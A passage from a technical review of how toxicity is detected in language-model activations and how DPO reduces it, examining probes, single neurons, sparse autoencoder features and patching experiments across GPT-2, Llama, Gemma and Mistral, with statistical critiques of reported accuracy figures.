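Here **h**ₜ is the residual stream at token *t*, T is the number of tokens, **w** is the probe direction and b is a constant. Because the score is an average, a single toxic word affects it less in a longer text. Suppose a slur scores 10 and every other token scores −1. A comment with one slur averages 1.2 if it has 5 tokens and −0.45 if it has 20, so a probe with a threshold of zero labels only the short comment toxic. Averaging therefore works better for comments that are hostile throughout than for long posts with one slur.

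Another option is to use only the last token's activations. In models that write from left to right, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text. Atil and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and report that last-token probes consistently had a higher AUROC than probes on averaged activations. But the last position also has to represent what comes next, and the last token may be a full stop or part of a signature. The better choice may well differ between datasets, and trying both takes little extra work.

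Researchers who study single neurons usually take the highest activation anywhere in the text. One slur is then enough to give a long comment a high score, but a long comment is also more likely to produce a high value by chance.

### Fitting the probe

Logistic regression estimates the probability that a text is toxic as p = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where **h** is the combined vector and σ the logistic function. Training minimises:

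−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖**w**‖²

The label yᵢ is 1 if the text is toxic and 0 otherwise. The sum grows when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The last term, L2 regularisation, keeps the weights small, and the constant λ sets its strength.

Regularisation matters because there are often fewer texts than dimensions. Wehner and Fritz trained each probe on 500 replies, and the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B has 1,152 dimensions. With so few replies, a flat boundary can separate their activations perfectly even if the labels are random, unless the activations are arranged unusually. Accuracy on the training texts is therefore no evidence that a probe detects toxicity.

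For the same reason, many different directions fit the training data about equally well. Wehner and Fritz trained several probes to detect the same thing in the same layer, each on a separate set of replies. The probes' directions had low cosine similarity with one another.

A probe direction is also easy to misread. It is the direction that best separates toxic from non-toxic texts, which can differ from the direction in which activations move when a text becomes toxic. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with means **μ**₁ and **μ**₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has:

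**w** ∝ Σ⁻¹(**μ**₁ − **μ**₀)

Suppose two dimensions each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, and toxic texts have a higher average in the first dimension but the same average in the second. The formula gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8). The second dimension gets a large negative weight, although toxicity doesn't change its average, because it helps the probe subtract variation that the two dimensions share. Researchers who want to know how activations change with toxicity can also look at the plain difference of means, **μ**₁ − **μ**₀.

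A probe fitted to rescaled activations has weights in rescaled units, so researchers must divide each weight by the standard deviation of its dimension before using the probe as a direction in the residual stream.

Most probing studies fit one probe per layer and keep the one with the highest validation score. That score is likely to be somewhat too high, because it is the best of several dozen and partly reflects chance, so the final accuracy should be measured on texts that weren't used to choose the probe. The test set also needs to be large enough, since a probe with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points when measured on 50 texts.

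Some researchers use the last layer regardless of its score, because there they can compare the probe direction with the unembedding rows without accounting for later layers. Lee and colleagues did this, as did Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), who used GPT-2 Large in *DAPI*.

### When 91% accuracy is close to zero skill

Cho and colleagues trained a single toxicity probe as a baseline for their own method and reported that it classified 91% of held-out comments correctly. Their data came from Jigsaw's Toxic Comment Classification Challenge and contain 15,294 toxic and 144,277 non-toxic comments. A program that answered "non-toxic" every time would be right for

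144,277 / 159,571 = 90.4%

of them. If the held-out comments had the same mixture, the probe improved on this program by about 0.6 percentage points.

The probe may still be useful, but we can't tell from its accuracy. The table shows two invented sets of results for 10,000 comments, with the same share of toxic comments as in the Jigsaw data. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic.

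| Classifier | Toxic comments found | Toxic comments missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "non-toxic" | 0 | 958 | 0 | 90.4% | 0% | undefined |
| Probe, high threshold | 120 | 838 | 62 | 91.0% | 13% | 66% |
| Probe, low threshold | 750 | 208 | 692 | 91.0% | 78% | 52% |

With the high threshold, the probe misses seven out of eight toxic comments. With the low one, it finds most of them but wrongly flags almost as many non-toxic ones. Each threshold gives 900 errors, and the same probe could produce both sets of results. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the comments, so moving the threshold doesn't change it.

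Lee and colleagues reported 94% accuracy for their probe of GPT-2 medium. According to Cho and colleagues, the probe was trained on 90% of the same Jigsaw data and validated on the other 10%. If toxic comments were equally rare in the validation set, the probe made 600 errors per 10,000 comments, where always answering "not toxic" would make 958. That would be 37% fewer errors, a much smaller improvement than a reader might expect from the 94% figure. If half of the comments were toxic, always answering "not toxic" would make 5,000 errors, and the same 94% would be a much larger improvement.

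AUROC is not enough when someone wants to use a probe to find toxic text. The share of correct alarms depends on the proportion of toxic texts, π, as well as on recall, r, and the false alarm rate, f:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

A probe with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% has a precision of 90% if half of the texts are toxic. Its precision drops to 49% if 9.6% of the texts are toxic, as in the Jigsaw data, and to 8% if 1% are. Its AUROC is the same in all three cases. A report on a probe should therefore state the class balance and the AUROC, together with precision and recall at the threshold in use.

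### Control tasks and unused information

A high AUROC on new texts shows that the activations contain information about the labels, but it doesn't show how much of the score depends on what the probe itself learned. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using the example of a probe that predicts each word's part of speech. For the control task, they give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep that label wherever the word occurs. Words with the same label have nothing systematic in common, so the probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If a probe does almost as well on the random labels, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

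Toxicity labels apply to whole comments, so the control must be adapted. A researcher could draw a random list of ordinary words that are as frequent as common swearwords, and label every comment "positive" if it contains one of them. If a probe predicts these arbitrary labels as well as it predicts toxicity, its success with toxicity may come from being able to learn any list of words from the activations. The residual stream begins as the token's embedding, so the identity of each word is available from the start. A lexical baseline, which predicts toxicity from the words alone, tests for the same weakness.

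Even a selective probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose two dimensions of the residual stream are both 1 on toxic text and 0 on other text, and later layers respond only to the first. Logistic regression has no access to the later layers, and L2 regularisation favours equal weights on the two dimensions, because for a given total weight, w₁² + w₂² is smallest when w₁ = w₂. Half of the probe's weight therefore goes to a dimension with no effect on the output. A probe trained on that dimension alone would still have a perfect AUROC. Finding out which dimension the model uses requires an experiment that changes the activations.

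### One toxicity direction or several

Most studies fit a single toxicity probe, which in effect treats insults, threats and obscenities as differing from harmless text in the same way. This assumption is hard to test with a single probe on Jigsaw's data because some categories are rare. Cho and colleagues report 8,449 obscene comments and 7,877 insults but only 1,405 identity attacks and 478 threats. Missing every threat would lower a probe's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

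Cho and colleagues therefore trained separate probe directions for obscenity, insult, identity attack and threat, and another on the 5,707 toxic comments that belonged to no specific category. The four-category classifier had an accuracy of 76%. The categories overlap, so the accuracy has no simple baseline, but always answering "obscene" would score 46% if each label counted as a separate example.

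The directions for insult and obscenity had a cosine similarity of 0.76. All other pairs were below 0.5, and the lowest was 0.15, between threats and the leftover category. Two random directions in GPT-2 Large's 1,280-dimensional activation space would usually have a similarity between −0.06 and 0.06. The categories' directions therefore seem to be related, but they are far from identical.

Cho and colleagues also looked for the tokens closest to each direction. The insult and obscenity probes gave nearly the same list of swearwords, headed by f\*ck, as did the single toxicity probe. The list for threats included "murdering" but also "ThumbnailImage", an unrelated fragment. The estimate of this direction is probably poor because there were so few examples. The identity-attack probe gave "gays", "homosexuals" and "Jews", which name the groups under attack and aren't insults in themselves.

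To make the directions more distinct, the team added a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_classification + λ Σ_{i<j} |cos(**w**ᵢ, **w**ⱼ)|

With λ set to 0.01, the similarity between threat and insult fell from 0.25 to 0.02, and that between threat and obscenity from 0.18 to 0.01. The threat list also improved and now contained "kill", "stabbing" and "fatalities". Accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. A researcher can thus change the angles between the probes considerably with almost no loss of accuracy, so the angles are weak evidence of how the categories are arranged inside the model. The similarity between insult and obscenity remained high, at 0.71, perhaps because many comments have both labels.

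Some evidence suggests that separate directions help in practice. Subtracting the single probe direction during generation lowered the average Perspective score on the challenge prompts from 0.415 to 0.224, while using the category probes lowered it to 0.089. But DAPI also chooses a direction separately for each token and adjusts how much of it to subtract, so the number of directions may explain only part of the difference.

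The direction may also change from layer to layer. Atil and colleagues trained probes at many layers of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the probes' weight vectors. Vectors from neighbouring layers were moderately similar, but most other pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Similarity was lowest in the early layers and higher near the output. The researchers conclude that the representation of toxicity rotates as text passes through the network, so no single direction describes it at every depth. This fits the drift between layers that Belrose and colleagues found with the tuned lens.

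Some of the difference between layers could be noise. Wehner and Fritz's probes of a single layer had low similarity, so probes can point in different directions without any rotation. The best direction also depends on the covariance matrix, so it can turn when other features change, even if the mean difference between toxic and non-toxic text stays the same. Two probes of the same layer, each trained on half of the data, would show how much similarity to expect without rotation. A more direct test would be to apply the probe from layer 10 to the activations of layer 20. If its AUROC stayed high, the two layers would share a usable toxicity direction despite the low cosine similarity.

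Atil and colleagues also examined the weights of the layer 11 probe. The weights are spread roughly symmetrically around zero, between −0.45 and 0.45, and no small group of dimensions stands out. The team takes this as a sign that toxicity is distributed across the whole layer and that changing one neuron would have little effect. But L2 regularisation favours spread-out weights, so a probe that allows only a few non-zero weights would be a fairer test.

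### Single neurons as classifiers

A neuron's activation is a number, so it can serve as a toxicity score without any training. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Whispering Experts* to rank the neurons of eight models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters. Their method, AurA, needs no probe, unlike that of Lee and colleagues, who had found toxic neurons by comparing value vectors with a probe direction.

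The ranking uses 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Jigsaw's data. For each comment, Suau and colleagues record each neuron's highest response at any token, before the nonlinear function. They then use AUROC to measure how well each neuron's maxima separate the two groups. "Neuron" here includes the outputs of every linear layer outside attention. An earlier version of the method used average precision, which, unlike AUROC, depends on the proportion of toxic comments.

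AurA then weakens each neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by multiplying its response by:

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.9 keeps 20% of its response, and one with 0.51 keeps 98%. The smallest factors that Suau and colleagues found were roughly 0.2 to 0.3, corresponding to an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.90, so the best single neurons are fairly good toxicity detectors. Among the models' best neurons, Mistral 7B's was the strongest and GPT-2 XL's the weakest.

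These values are much too high to be chance. For a neuron that carries no information, the standard error of the AUROC with n₁ toxic and n₀ non-toxic comments is:

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)]

With groups of 500 and 2,000 comments, the AUROC of an uninformative neuron has a standard deviation of 0.014. Among 98,304 uninformative neurons, as many as GPT-2 medium has in total, the highest AUROC expected by chance would be about 0.56. An AUROC of 0.51 or 0.52 is therefore no evidence that a neuron responds to toxicity. AurA includes neurons with AUROCs this low but barely changes them.

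Suau and colleagues also checked that the ranking picks out neurons that affect the output. In MPT-7B, AurA lowered the toxicity score from 0.333 to 0.187 and raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 5.98 to 6.32. Weakening randomly chosen neurons raised perplexity but left toxicity almost unchanged. Setting every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 to zero ruined the model, raising perplexity above 1,000, so many of those neurons evidently affect more than toxicity.

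The ranking also depends on what Jigsaw's raters called toxic. AurA failed against some instructions that told a model to be unethical and foolish, and Suau and colleagues suspect that the Jigsaw comments don't cover these qualities.

### Why neurons average 55% and layers 63%

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, argue that single neurons are unreliable toxicity detectors and that whole layers do better. On Jigsaw comments, neurons had an average AUROC of 54.7% across four models (BERT, BART, Llama 3.1 and Ministral) and layers had 63.3%, a gain of 8.7 percentage points. Shaik and colleagues report the gain as 15.84 percentage points, but 15.84% is the relative gain (8.66 divided by 54.66). On Chinese social media posts, the AUROC was 56.9% for neurons and 61.0% for layers, a gain of 4.1 points. The paper also introduces EigenShift, which reduces toxicity by editing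 the unembedding matrix.

Both numbers look low next to a probe accuracy of 91%. One reason is that Shaik and colleagues used k-means clustering instead of training a probe on the layers. K-means divides the activations into two groups of similar vectors without using the labels, and they then checked how well the groups matched the labels. Clustering finds the largest differences, which may be in topic, length or style. A supervised probe can easily find a toxicity signal even when it is weak compared with these, so the 63.3% is a low estimate of what a layer encodes.

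Class balance explains more of the gap. Cluster membership is a yes-or-no score, so its AUROC is the average of recall and the share of non-toxic comments classified correctly. By this measure, the two invented probes with 91% accuracy in the earlier table would score 56% and 85%. The clusters' 63% therefore can't be compared directly with 91% accuracy on data that are nine-tenths non-toxic.

The paper's 55.0% figure for neurons is low because it averages many weak ones. It also can't be an average over all neurons. In Llama 3.1, only 18.6% of neurons had an AUROC above 0.5, and 7.1% were above 0.55. Even if every neuron had the highest AUROC these shares allow, the average over the whole model would be 54.1%, which is below 55.0%. Shaik and colleagues presumably averaged over neurons that had passed some cutoff. Either way, the comparison is between typical neurons and whole layers. The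 best neurons in AurA scored 85% to 90%, far above any of these layers. Still, the results show that most neurons carry little information about toxicity and that an AUROC above 0.5 is too lax a criterion for calling a neuron an expert.

It is odd that so few neurons were above 0.5. If most neurons had nothing to do with toxicity, about half should be above 0.5 and half below, but the share above was between 11% and 23% in the four models. Differences in length could produce this pattern. Suppose a neuron's responses are independent of toxicity and equally variable at every token. In a toxic comment with T₁ tokens and a non-toxic one with T₀, the chance that the higher maximum is in the toxic comment is:

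T₁ / (T₁ + T₀)

If the toxic comment has 40 tokens and the harmless one 60, an uninformative neuron has a 0.4 probability of reaching its higher maximum in the toxic comment, because the longer text has more chances to produce a high value. If toxic comments are shorter on average, every uninformative neuron would therefore have an AUROC below 0.5. When neurons are ranked by their maximum, comparing comments of similar length reduces this bias. Reporting how well length alone predicts the label would at least show how much length could affect the ranking.

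Shaik and colleagues also compared layers. In models that generate text, toxic and non-toxic comments formed the clearest clusters about 60% to 80% of the way through the network, and the clusters were less clear in the final layers. They attribute the decline to the final layers' role in choosing the next word. A probe on the last layer, as in Lee and colleagues' work, may therefore underestimate how much toxicity information the model holds.

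### Sparse autoencoder features as classifiers

Sparse autoencoder features, which are learned directions, are another set of units to test. In May 2026, the Qwen Team published *Qwen-Scope*, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models. The toxicity experiments use Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, whose autoencoders have about 32,000 and 64,000 features per layer. At most 50 or 100 of these are active at any token.

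The Qwen Team built a toxicity classifier from these features without training any weights. They used a dataset in 13 languages, with about 5,000 texts in each. For each language, they took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic texts to choose features and kept 500 of each for testing. A feature fires on a text if it is active at one or more tokens. They ranked the features of each layer by the difference in firing rate:

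Δ = P(fires | toxic) − P(fires | non-toxic)

The classifier uses the top 1, 2, 5 or 10 features and labels a text toxic if any of them is active. On the English test texts, it had an F1 score above 0.90 at the best layer of each model. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The best layers were again in the middle to later part of the network.

This ranking is close to AurA's. If each text is scored only by whether a feature fires, that feature's AUROC is (1 + Δ)/2. A feature that fires on 90% of toxic and 10% of non-toxic texts has a Δ of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.9. The main difference is that AurA ranks texts by the strength of the response, which the Qwen Team's rule doesn't use.

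Adding features beyond the first few brought little improvement. The "any feature" rule helps explain why, since an added feature can make the classifier call more texts toxic but never fewer. If ten features each fire independently on 2% of harmless texts, the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Longer texts are again more likely to be flagged, because each token gives the features another chance to fire.

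The F1 score above 0.90 comes from a test set in which half of the texts were toxic. A classifier with 90% precision and recall on this set would have a precision of 49% on data with Jigsaw's proportion of toxic texts, and its F1 score would fall to 0.63. The score is also slightly optimistic because it comes from the layer that scored highest on the test texts. The Qwen Team found a way to avoid this by choosing the layer whose best feature has the largest Δ in the selection data. In most cases, this layer was the best or close to it.

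The Qwen Team did not compare their features with a trained probe or a lexical baseline in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the features do more than respond to swearwords, or whether a logistic regression on the same activations would do better. The features have two practical advantages. A researcher can trace each alarm to a particular feature and token, and the classifier needs few labels once the autoencoder exists. With 10% of the selection data, it kept about 99% of its performance.

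Features that the Qwen Team had chosen on English texts also worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Swearwords differ between these languages, so the features that transfer must respond to something more general than particular English words. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, similarly found that the same neurons in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, responded to toxic prompts in several languages. DPO training on English text alone cut the probability of a toxic continuation from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages, though toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

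## Which neurons count as toxic under each method

Researchers can combine word counts and probes to look for the MLP neurons that make a model toxic. Lee and colleagues did this in GPT-2 medium and concluded that DPO makes the model less toxic by reducing those neurons' activation. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Beyond Toxic Neurons* and traced most of the reduction in toxicity to other neurons.

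### Choosing 128 neurons in GPT-2 medium

Lee and colleagues started from their probe of the last layer's residual stream. They compared its direction **w** with the value vector of every MLP neuron, using cosine similarity:

cos(**v**ᵢ, **w**) = (**v**ᵢ · **w**) / (‖**v**ᵢ‖ ‖**w**‖)

The toxic set is the 128 neurons with the highest similarity, and other cutoffs reportedly gave similar results. Projecting the neurons' value vectors onto the vocabulary shows which words each one promotes. Neuron 770 in layer 19, which ranks first, promotes swearwords. Others promote insults that a list of obscene words would miss, such as "delusional" and "arrogant" for neuron 771 in layer 12, or "shameful" and "coward" for neuron 255 in layer 16.

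A ranking has a top 128 even if the model contains no toxic neurons. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine similarity between random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the top 128 of 98,304 random vectors would all have a similarity above roughly 0.09. The evidence for calling these neurons toxic comes from the words they promote and from experiments that change the neurons.

### Why the word check isn't independent

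The tokens nearest to the probe direction in GPT-2 medium are swearwords, with c\*nt and f\*ck the closest. A value vector close to the probe therefore tends to be close to those words too.

Suppose a swearword's unembedding row has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the probe, and a value vector has a similarity of 0.4 with it. If the row and the value vector have nothing else in common, their expected similarity to each other is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which is almost four standard deviations above zero. If the other tokens pointed in random directions, only about three of GPT-2's 50,257 would score higher, so the swearword would probably be among the neuron's top ten tokens. The similarities of 0.3 and 0.4 are invented, but the example shows that choosing neurons by probe similarity can produce toxic top tokens without any further connection between the neuron and toxicity.

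The word lists help illustrate what the probe selected. To test whether the two measures agree, a researcher could count toxic words for all 98,304 value vectors without using the probe, then compare the 128 highest scorers with the probe's 128. By chance, the two sets would share an average of 128 × 128 / 98,304 = 0.17 neurons, so even ten shared neurons would be strong evidence of agreement.

The word check can still disagree with the probe. Yang and colleagues printed the top tokens of value vectors at ranks between 1 and 130. They found "horrible" and "offending" at rank 59, but "Frenchman" and "youngster" at rank 62, and "weed" and "Timber" at rank 128. They estimate that toxic words stop at around rank 60. By that estimate, more than half of the 128 neurons would fail a word count. Those neurons may contribute to toxicity without promoting any particular toxic word, or they may be near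 the probe by chance.

Researchers can also apply the word check to the probe itself. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two sets of Olmo-1B models from scratch. They trained one set only on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the other on the same amount of C4 plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 25% of the training data. They then trained probes on Jigsaw comments, took the most accurate layer of each model, and looked at the 50 tokens nearest to the probe direction. Of these, they counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model without 4chan data and about 11 for the model with it.

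They interpret the difference as a sign that the second model understands toxicity better. The evidence is weak, because chance would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five if the tokens were independent draws. The second model was also trained on many more swearwords, which could improve its representation of those words without improving its representation of hostility in general. In a separate test, probes on the attention heads of the 4chan-trained model were 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points more accurate on average. The toxic-word count can thus almost double while probe accuracy changes only slightly. Even in the 4chan-trained model, about 39 of the 50 tokens nearest to a working toxicity probe were not toxic words.

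### Looking for kinds of toxicity among the neurons

To find themes among the 128 neurons, Lee and colleagues stacked the neurons' value vectors into a 128-by-1,024 matrix and applied singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each one.

If SVD is applied to two value vectors, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and the probe direction is (1, 0), both vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the probe. Their squared components add up to 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 along the first axis and 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 along the second, so the leading SVD direction is the second axis, which is perpendicular to the probe. SVD can pick out how toxic neurons differ as well as what they share. Its directions also have no fixed sign, so a researcher has to look at the tokens for both a direction and its opposite.

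In Lee and colleagues' decomposition, the leading direction promotes swearwords and insults such as "losers". The next two promote sexual terms, and one of them promotes mostly words for women and their bodies. Yang and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same model and found swearwords, then mild insults such as "stupid", then sexual terms. The themes are similar but don't match one for one, so how they divide probably depends on details of the probe and the selection.

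Yang and colleagues tried to replace the probe with these three directions but gave up because 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards at least one toxic direction and away from another, so they could not label most neurons toxic or anti-toxic. Chance alone would produce almost the same figure. A random vector is equally likely to point towards or away from each of three perpendicular directions, so the probability that all three signs agree is 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, and the other 75% of vectors have mixed signs. The result suggests that most neurons have little to do with any of the three directions, and it isn't evidence that toxic neurons mix several kinds of toxicity.

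### How Lee and colleagues explain DPO

Lee and colleagues first checked that MLP layers matter for toxic output. They took 295 prompts for which GPT-2's next token was "sh\*t" and decoded the residual stream after each attention and MLP step. The largest increases in the word's probability all came from MLP layers. After DPO, these increases were much smaller.

DPO barely changes the value vectors, so the difference has to come from the activations. Lee and colleagues averaged the activations of toxic neurons over the challenge prompts and the 20 tokens that the model generated after each. The activations of the top neurons fell after DPO. In their account, DPO shifts the residual stream so that it no longer triggers these neurons. They write the shift just before the MLP of layer ℓ as:

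δ_ℓ = x_ℓ(after DPO) − x_ℓ(before DPO)

A neuron's activation region is the set of residual streams that have a positive dot product with the neuron's key vector. The shift δ moves the residual stream out of the toxic neurons' regions, while the neurons themselves stay in place.

The shift comes from the layers before layer 19, where most value vectors had moved slightly in the direction opposite to δ. Lee and colleagues explain this by GPT-2's nonlinearity, GELU, which gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is −0.1 and DPO changes its value vector by −0.02δ. The change then adds (−0.1) × (−0.02δ) = 0.002δ to the residual stream. Five hundred such neurons would produce the whole shift, though none of their weights had changed much.

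To test the account, Lee and colleagues took the DPO model, chose the seven neurons most similar to the probe, and multiplied their key vectors by ten. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about the same as the original model's 0.453, and perplexity hardly changed, so DPO had left the model able to produce toxic text.

The scaling makes active neurons more active. A dot product of 0.5 gives a GELU output of about 0.35, and a dot product of 5 gives about 5, more than 14 times as much. Lee and colleagues say that the scaling enlarges the activation regions, but by their own definition it doesn't, because multiplying a dot product by ten never changes its sign. The experiment shows that seven neurons can restore toxicity when they are far more active than usual, but it doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active.

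### Quieting the toxic neurons and nothing else

Yang and colleagues tested that step directly by activation patching. They ran the original GPT-2 medium, set the activations of the 128 toxic neurons to their levels after DPO, and left the other neurons alone. If DPO worked mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect. In this experiment they measured toxicity with Perspective API on the challenge prompts, as Lee and colleagues had done.

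| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity score | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 0% |
| DPO | 0.208 | 100% |
| 128 toxic neurons set to their levels after DPO | 0.404 | 20% |
| Only the 36 with positive activations set to those levels | 0.409 | 18% |
| 128 toxic neurons set to zero | 0.409 | 18% |
| Only the 36 with positive activations set to zero | 0.398 | 22% |

The shares follow from the scores. For the 128 patched neurons, the calculation is:

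(0.453 − 0.404) / (0.453 − 0.208) = 0.049 / 0.245 = 20%

Only 36 of the 128 neurons had a positive average activation before DPO. The rest were slightly negative, so they pushed the residual stream away from their toxic value vectors. Setting them to zero removes this push, which is why zeroing only the 36 positive neurons lowered toxicity more than zeroing all 128. Even setting activations all the way to zero achieved only 22% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. This is stronger evidence than the patching result alone against the explanation that DPO works by quieting these neurons.

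### Why 4.9% and 18% describe the same neurons

Yang and colleagues also estimated the contribution of toxic neurons without generating any text. They calculated how far each neuron's output along the probe direction fell after DPO:

Δᵢ = (mᵢ **v**ᵢ − mᵢ′ **v**ᵢ′) · **w** / ‖**w**‖

The symbols with a prime are the values after DPO. By this measure, toxic neurons whose positive activations had fallen accounted for 4.9% of the total reduction. Patching the 36 positively activated neurons gave 18%. (The drop of 0.049 in the toxicity score after patching all 128 looks like the same figure, but it is a difference on Perspective's scale.)

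The two percentages measure different things. The projection measures only what a neuron writes directly along the probe direction. In a patching experiment, later layers receive the changed residual stream, so reducing the activation of a neuron in layer 12 can alter the activations of thousands of neurons after it. A neuron may also strongly promote one swearword but have only a modest projection onto the probe. If suppressing it makes the model choose a harmless word instead, Perspective's score for the whole continuation can drop sharply.

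The two methods also seem to use different denominators. Patching divides a drop in the score by DPO's net effect. The projection total appears to include only neurons whose output along the probe fell, since Yang and colleagues' breakdown of it by neuron type adds up to 100%. Output along the probe rose for many other neurons. If those increases cancelled half of the total, toxic neurons would account for 9.8% of the net change.

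Both percentages suggest that most of DPO's effect comes from outside these neurons. Neither is a fixed share of that effect, because the effects of different neurons don't simply add up. The patching figure is better evidence of whether quieting these neurons makes the text less toxic. The projection measures how much of the direct change along one direction passes through them.

### The same question in four models

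In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a later version of the study, Yang and colleagues added Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B and scored the output with Detoxify. They defined toxic neurons in two ways. The probe-based set contains the 256 neurons whose value vectors are most similar to the probe. The word-based set contains neurons with at least one toxic token among their ten nearest tokens. GPT-4o judged which tokens were toxic.

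| Model | MLP neurons | Word-based set | Share of all neurons | Probe-based set | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 59 | 0.060% | 256 | 0.26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 | 7 | 0.0015% | 256 | 0.056% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 239,616 | 3 | 0.0013% | 256 | 0.11% |
| Mistral 7B | 458,752 | 14 | 0.0031% | 256 | 0.056% |

Yang and colleagues fixed the probe-based set at the same size for every model, so its size can't show which model has more toxic neurons. The word-based count varies, but it depends on the tokenizer and GPT-4o's judgement as well as on the model. One of the three neurons counted in Gemma promotes "yes", "ridiculous", "absurd" and "ludicrous". One of the seven in Llama promotes "waste", "trash", "garbage" and "junk", which could be insults or refer to household rubbish.

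The two definitions give different results even for the neurons closest to the probe. Gemma's three word-based neurons rank 1st, 10th and 22nd in similarity to the probe, so 19 of the top 22 have no toxic token among their ten nearest tokens. In Mistral, one of the 14 word-based neurons ranks 45th, so at least 31 of the top 45 are not toxic by the word-based definition. Lee and colleagues' examples from GPT-2 therefore make the two measures look more closely matched than they are in larger models.

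The probes are also harder to interpret there. The tokens nearest to Llama's probe include "f\*ck" and "dirty", but also "kommen", German for "come", and the fragment "iyah".

Across the four models, toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The earlier result for GPT-2, about 20%, was near the top of that range. Under any of the definitions, reducing the activation of toxic neurons explains only a minority of DPO's effect.

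### Where the rest of the effect comes from

Yang and colleagues found small changes in activation throughout the network. After DPO, about 57,500 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or 58% of the total, contributed less along the probe direction, as did 52% to 53% of neurons in the other models. The remaining neurons contributed more along it, so DPO's net effect is the difference between two large and opposite changes.

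How much DPO changed a neuron had almost no correlation with the neuron's similarity to the probe (0.001 to 0.004), so DPO doesn't seem to single out the neurons that a probe would call toxic. In *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, a workshop version of the study, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) write that neurons with no toxic top tokens still matter because a small part of each value vector lies along the probe direction.

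A neuron's contribution to toxicity along the probe is its activation multiplied by its value vector's projection onto the probe. Both numbers can be positive or negative, which gives four groups of neurons. Yang and colleagues call a neuron toxic-aligned if its projection is positive and anti-toxic-aligned if its projection is negative. This table uses invented numbers to show how each group works.

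| Group | Projection | Activation before → after | Contribution before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, less positive activation | 0.2 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 0.20 → 0.16 |
| Toxic-aligned, more negative activation | 0.2 | −0.10 → −0.15 | −0.02 → −0.03 |
| Anti-toxic-aligned, less negative activation | −0.2 | −0.15 → −0.10 | 0.03 → 0.02 |
| Anti-toxic-aligned, more positive activation | −0.2 | 0.5 → 0.6 | −0.10 → −0.12 |

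Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only part of the top row. In GPT-2 medium, the neurons in that row and the anti-toxic-aligned neurons whose activations became less negative together accounted for 69.1% of the total reduction along the probe. Both groups pushed towards toxicity before DPO and pushed less afterwards. The remaining 30.9% came from neurons that already pushed away from toxicity and pushed harder after DPO.

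To test the groups, Yang and colleagues patched them, setting each neuron to its average activation after DPO. In the 2024 experiment on GPT-2 medium, patching the toxic-aligned neurons whose activations became less positive reproduced 48% of DPO's effect. Patching the anti-toxic-aligned neurons whose activations became less negative reproduced 18%. Patching both groups together reproduced 87%, more than the sum of 66%, so such percentages can't be added.

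Patching all four groups at once came close to DPO or exceeded it in every model. These scores come from the later experiments with Detoxify:

| Model | Original | DPO | All four groups patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.139 | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.278 | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.221 | 0.138 | 129% |

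Yang and colleagues also report a score of 0.191 for Mistral after DPO, which would reduce its share to 117%. A share can exceed 100% because patching leaves out the neurons that DPO moved towards toxicity. Patching only those neurons raised the toxicity score in all four models. In GPT-2 it also raised perplexity from about 22 to about 420, so the model was badly damaged as well as more toxic.

Patching left perplexity almost unchanged, but it lowered every model's F1 score, which measures how many words the model's continuations share with the original Wikipedia text. In GPT-2 medium, patching reduced F1 from 0.193 to 0.169, whereas the score after DPO was 0.195. Replacing activations with constant averages probably removes some information about the prompt.

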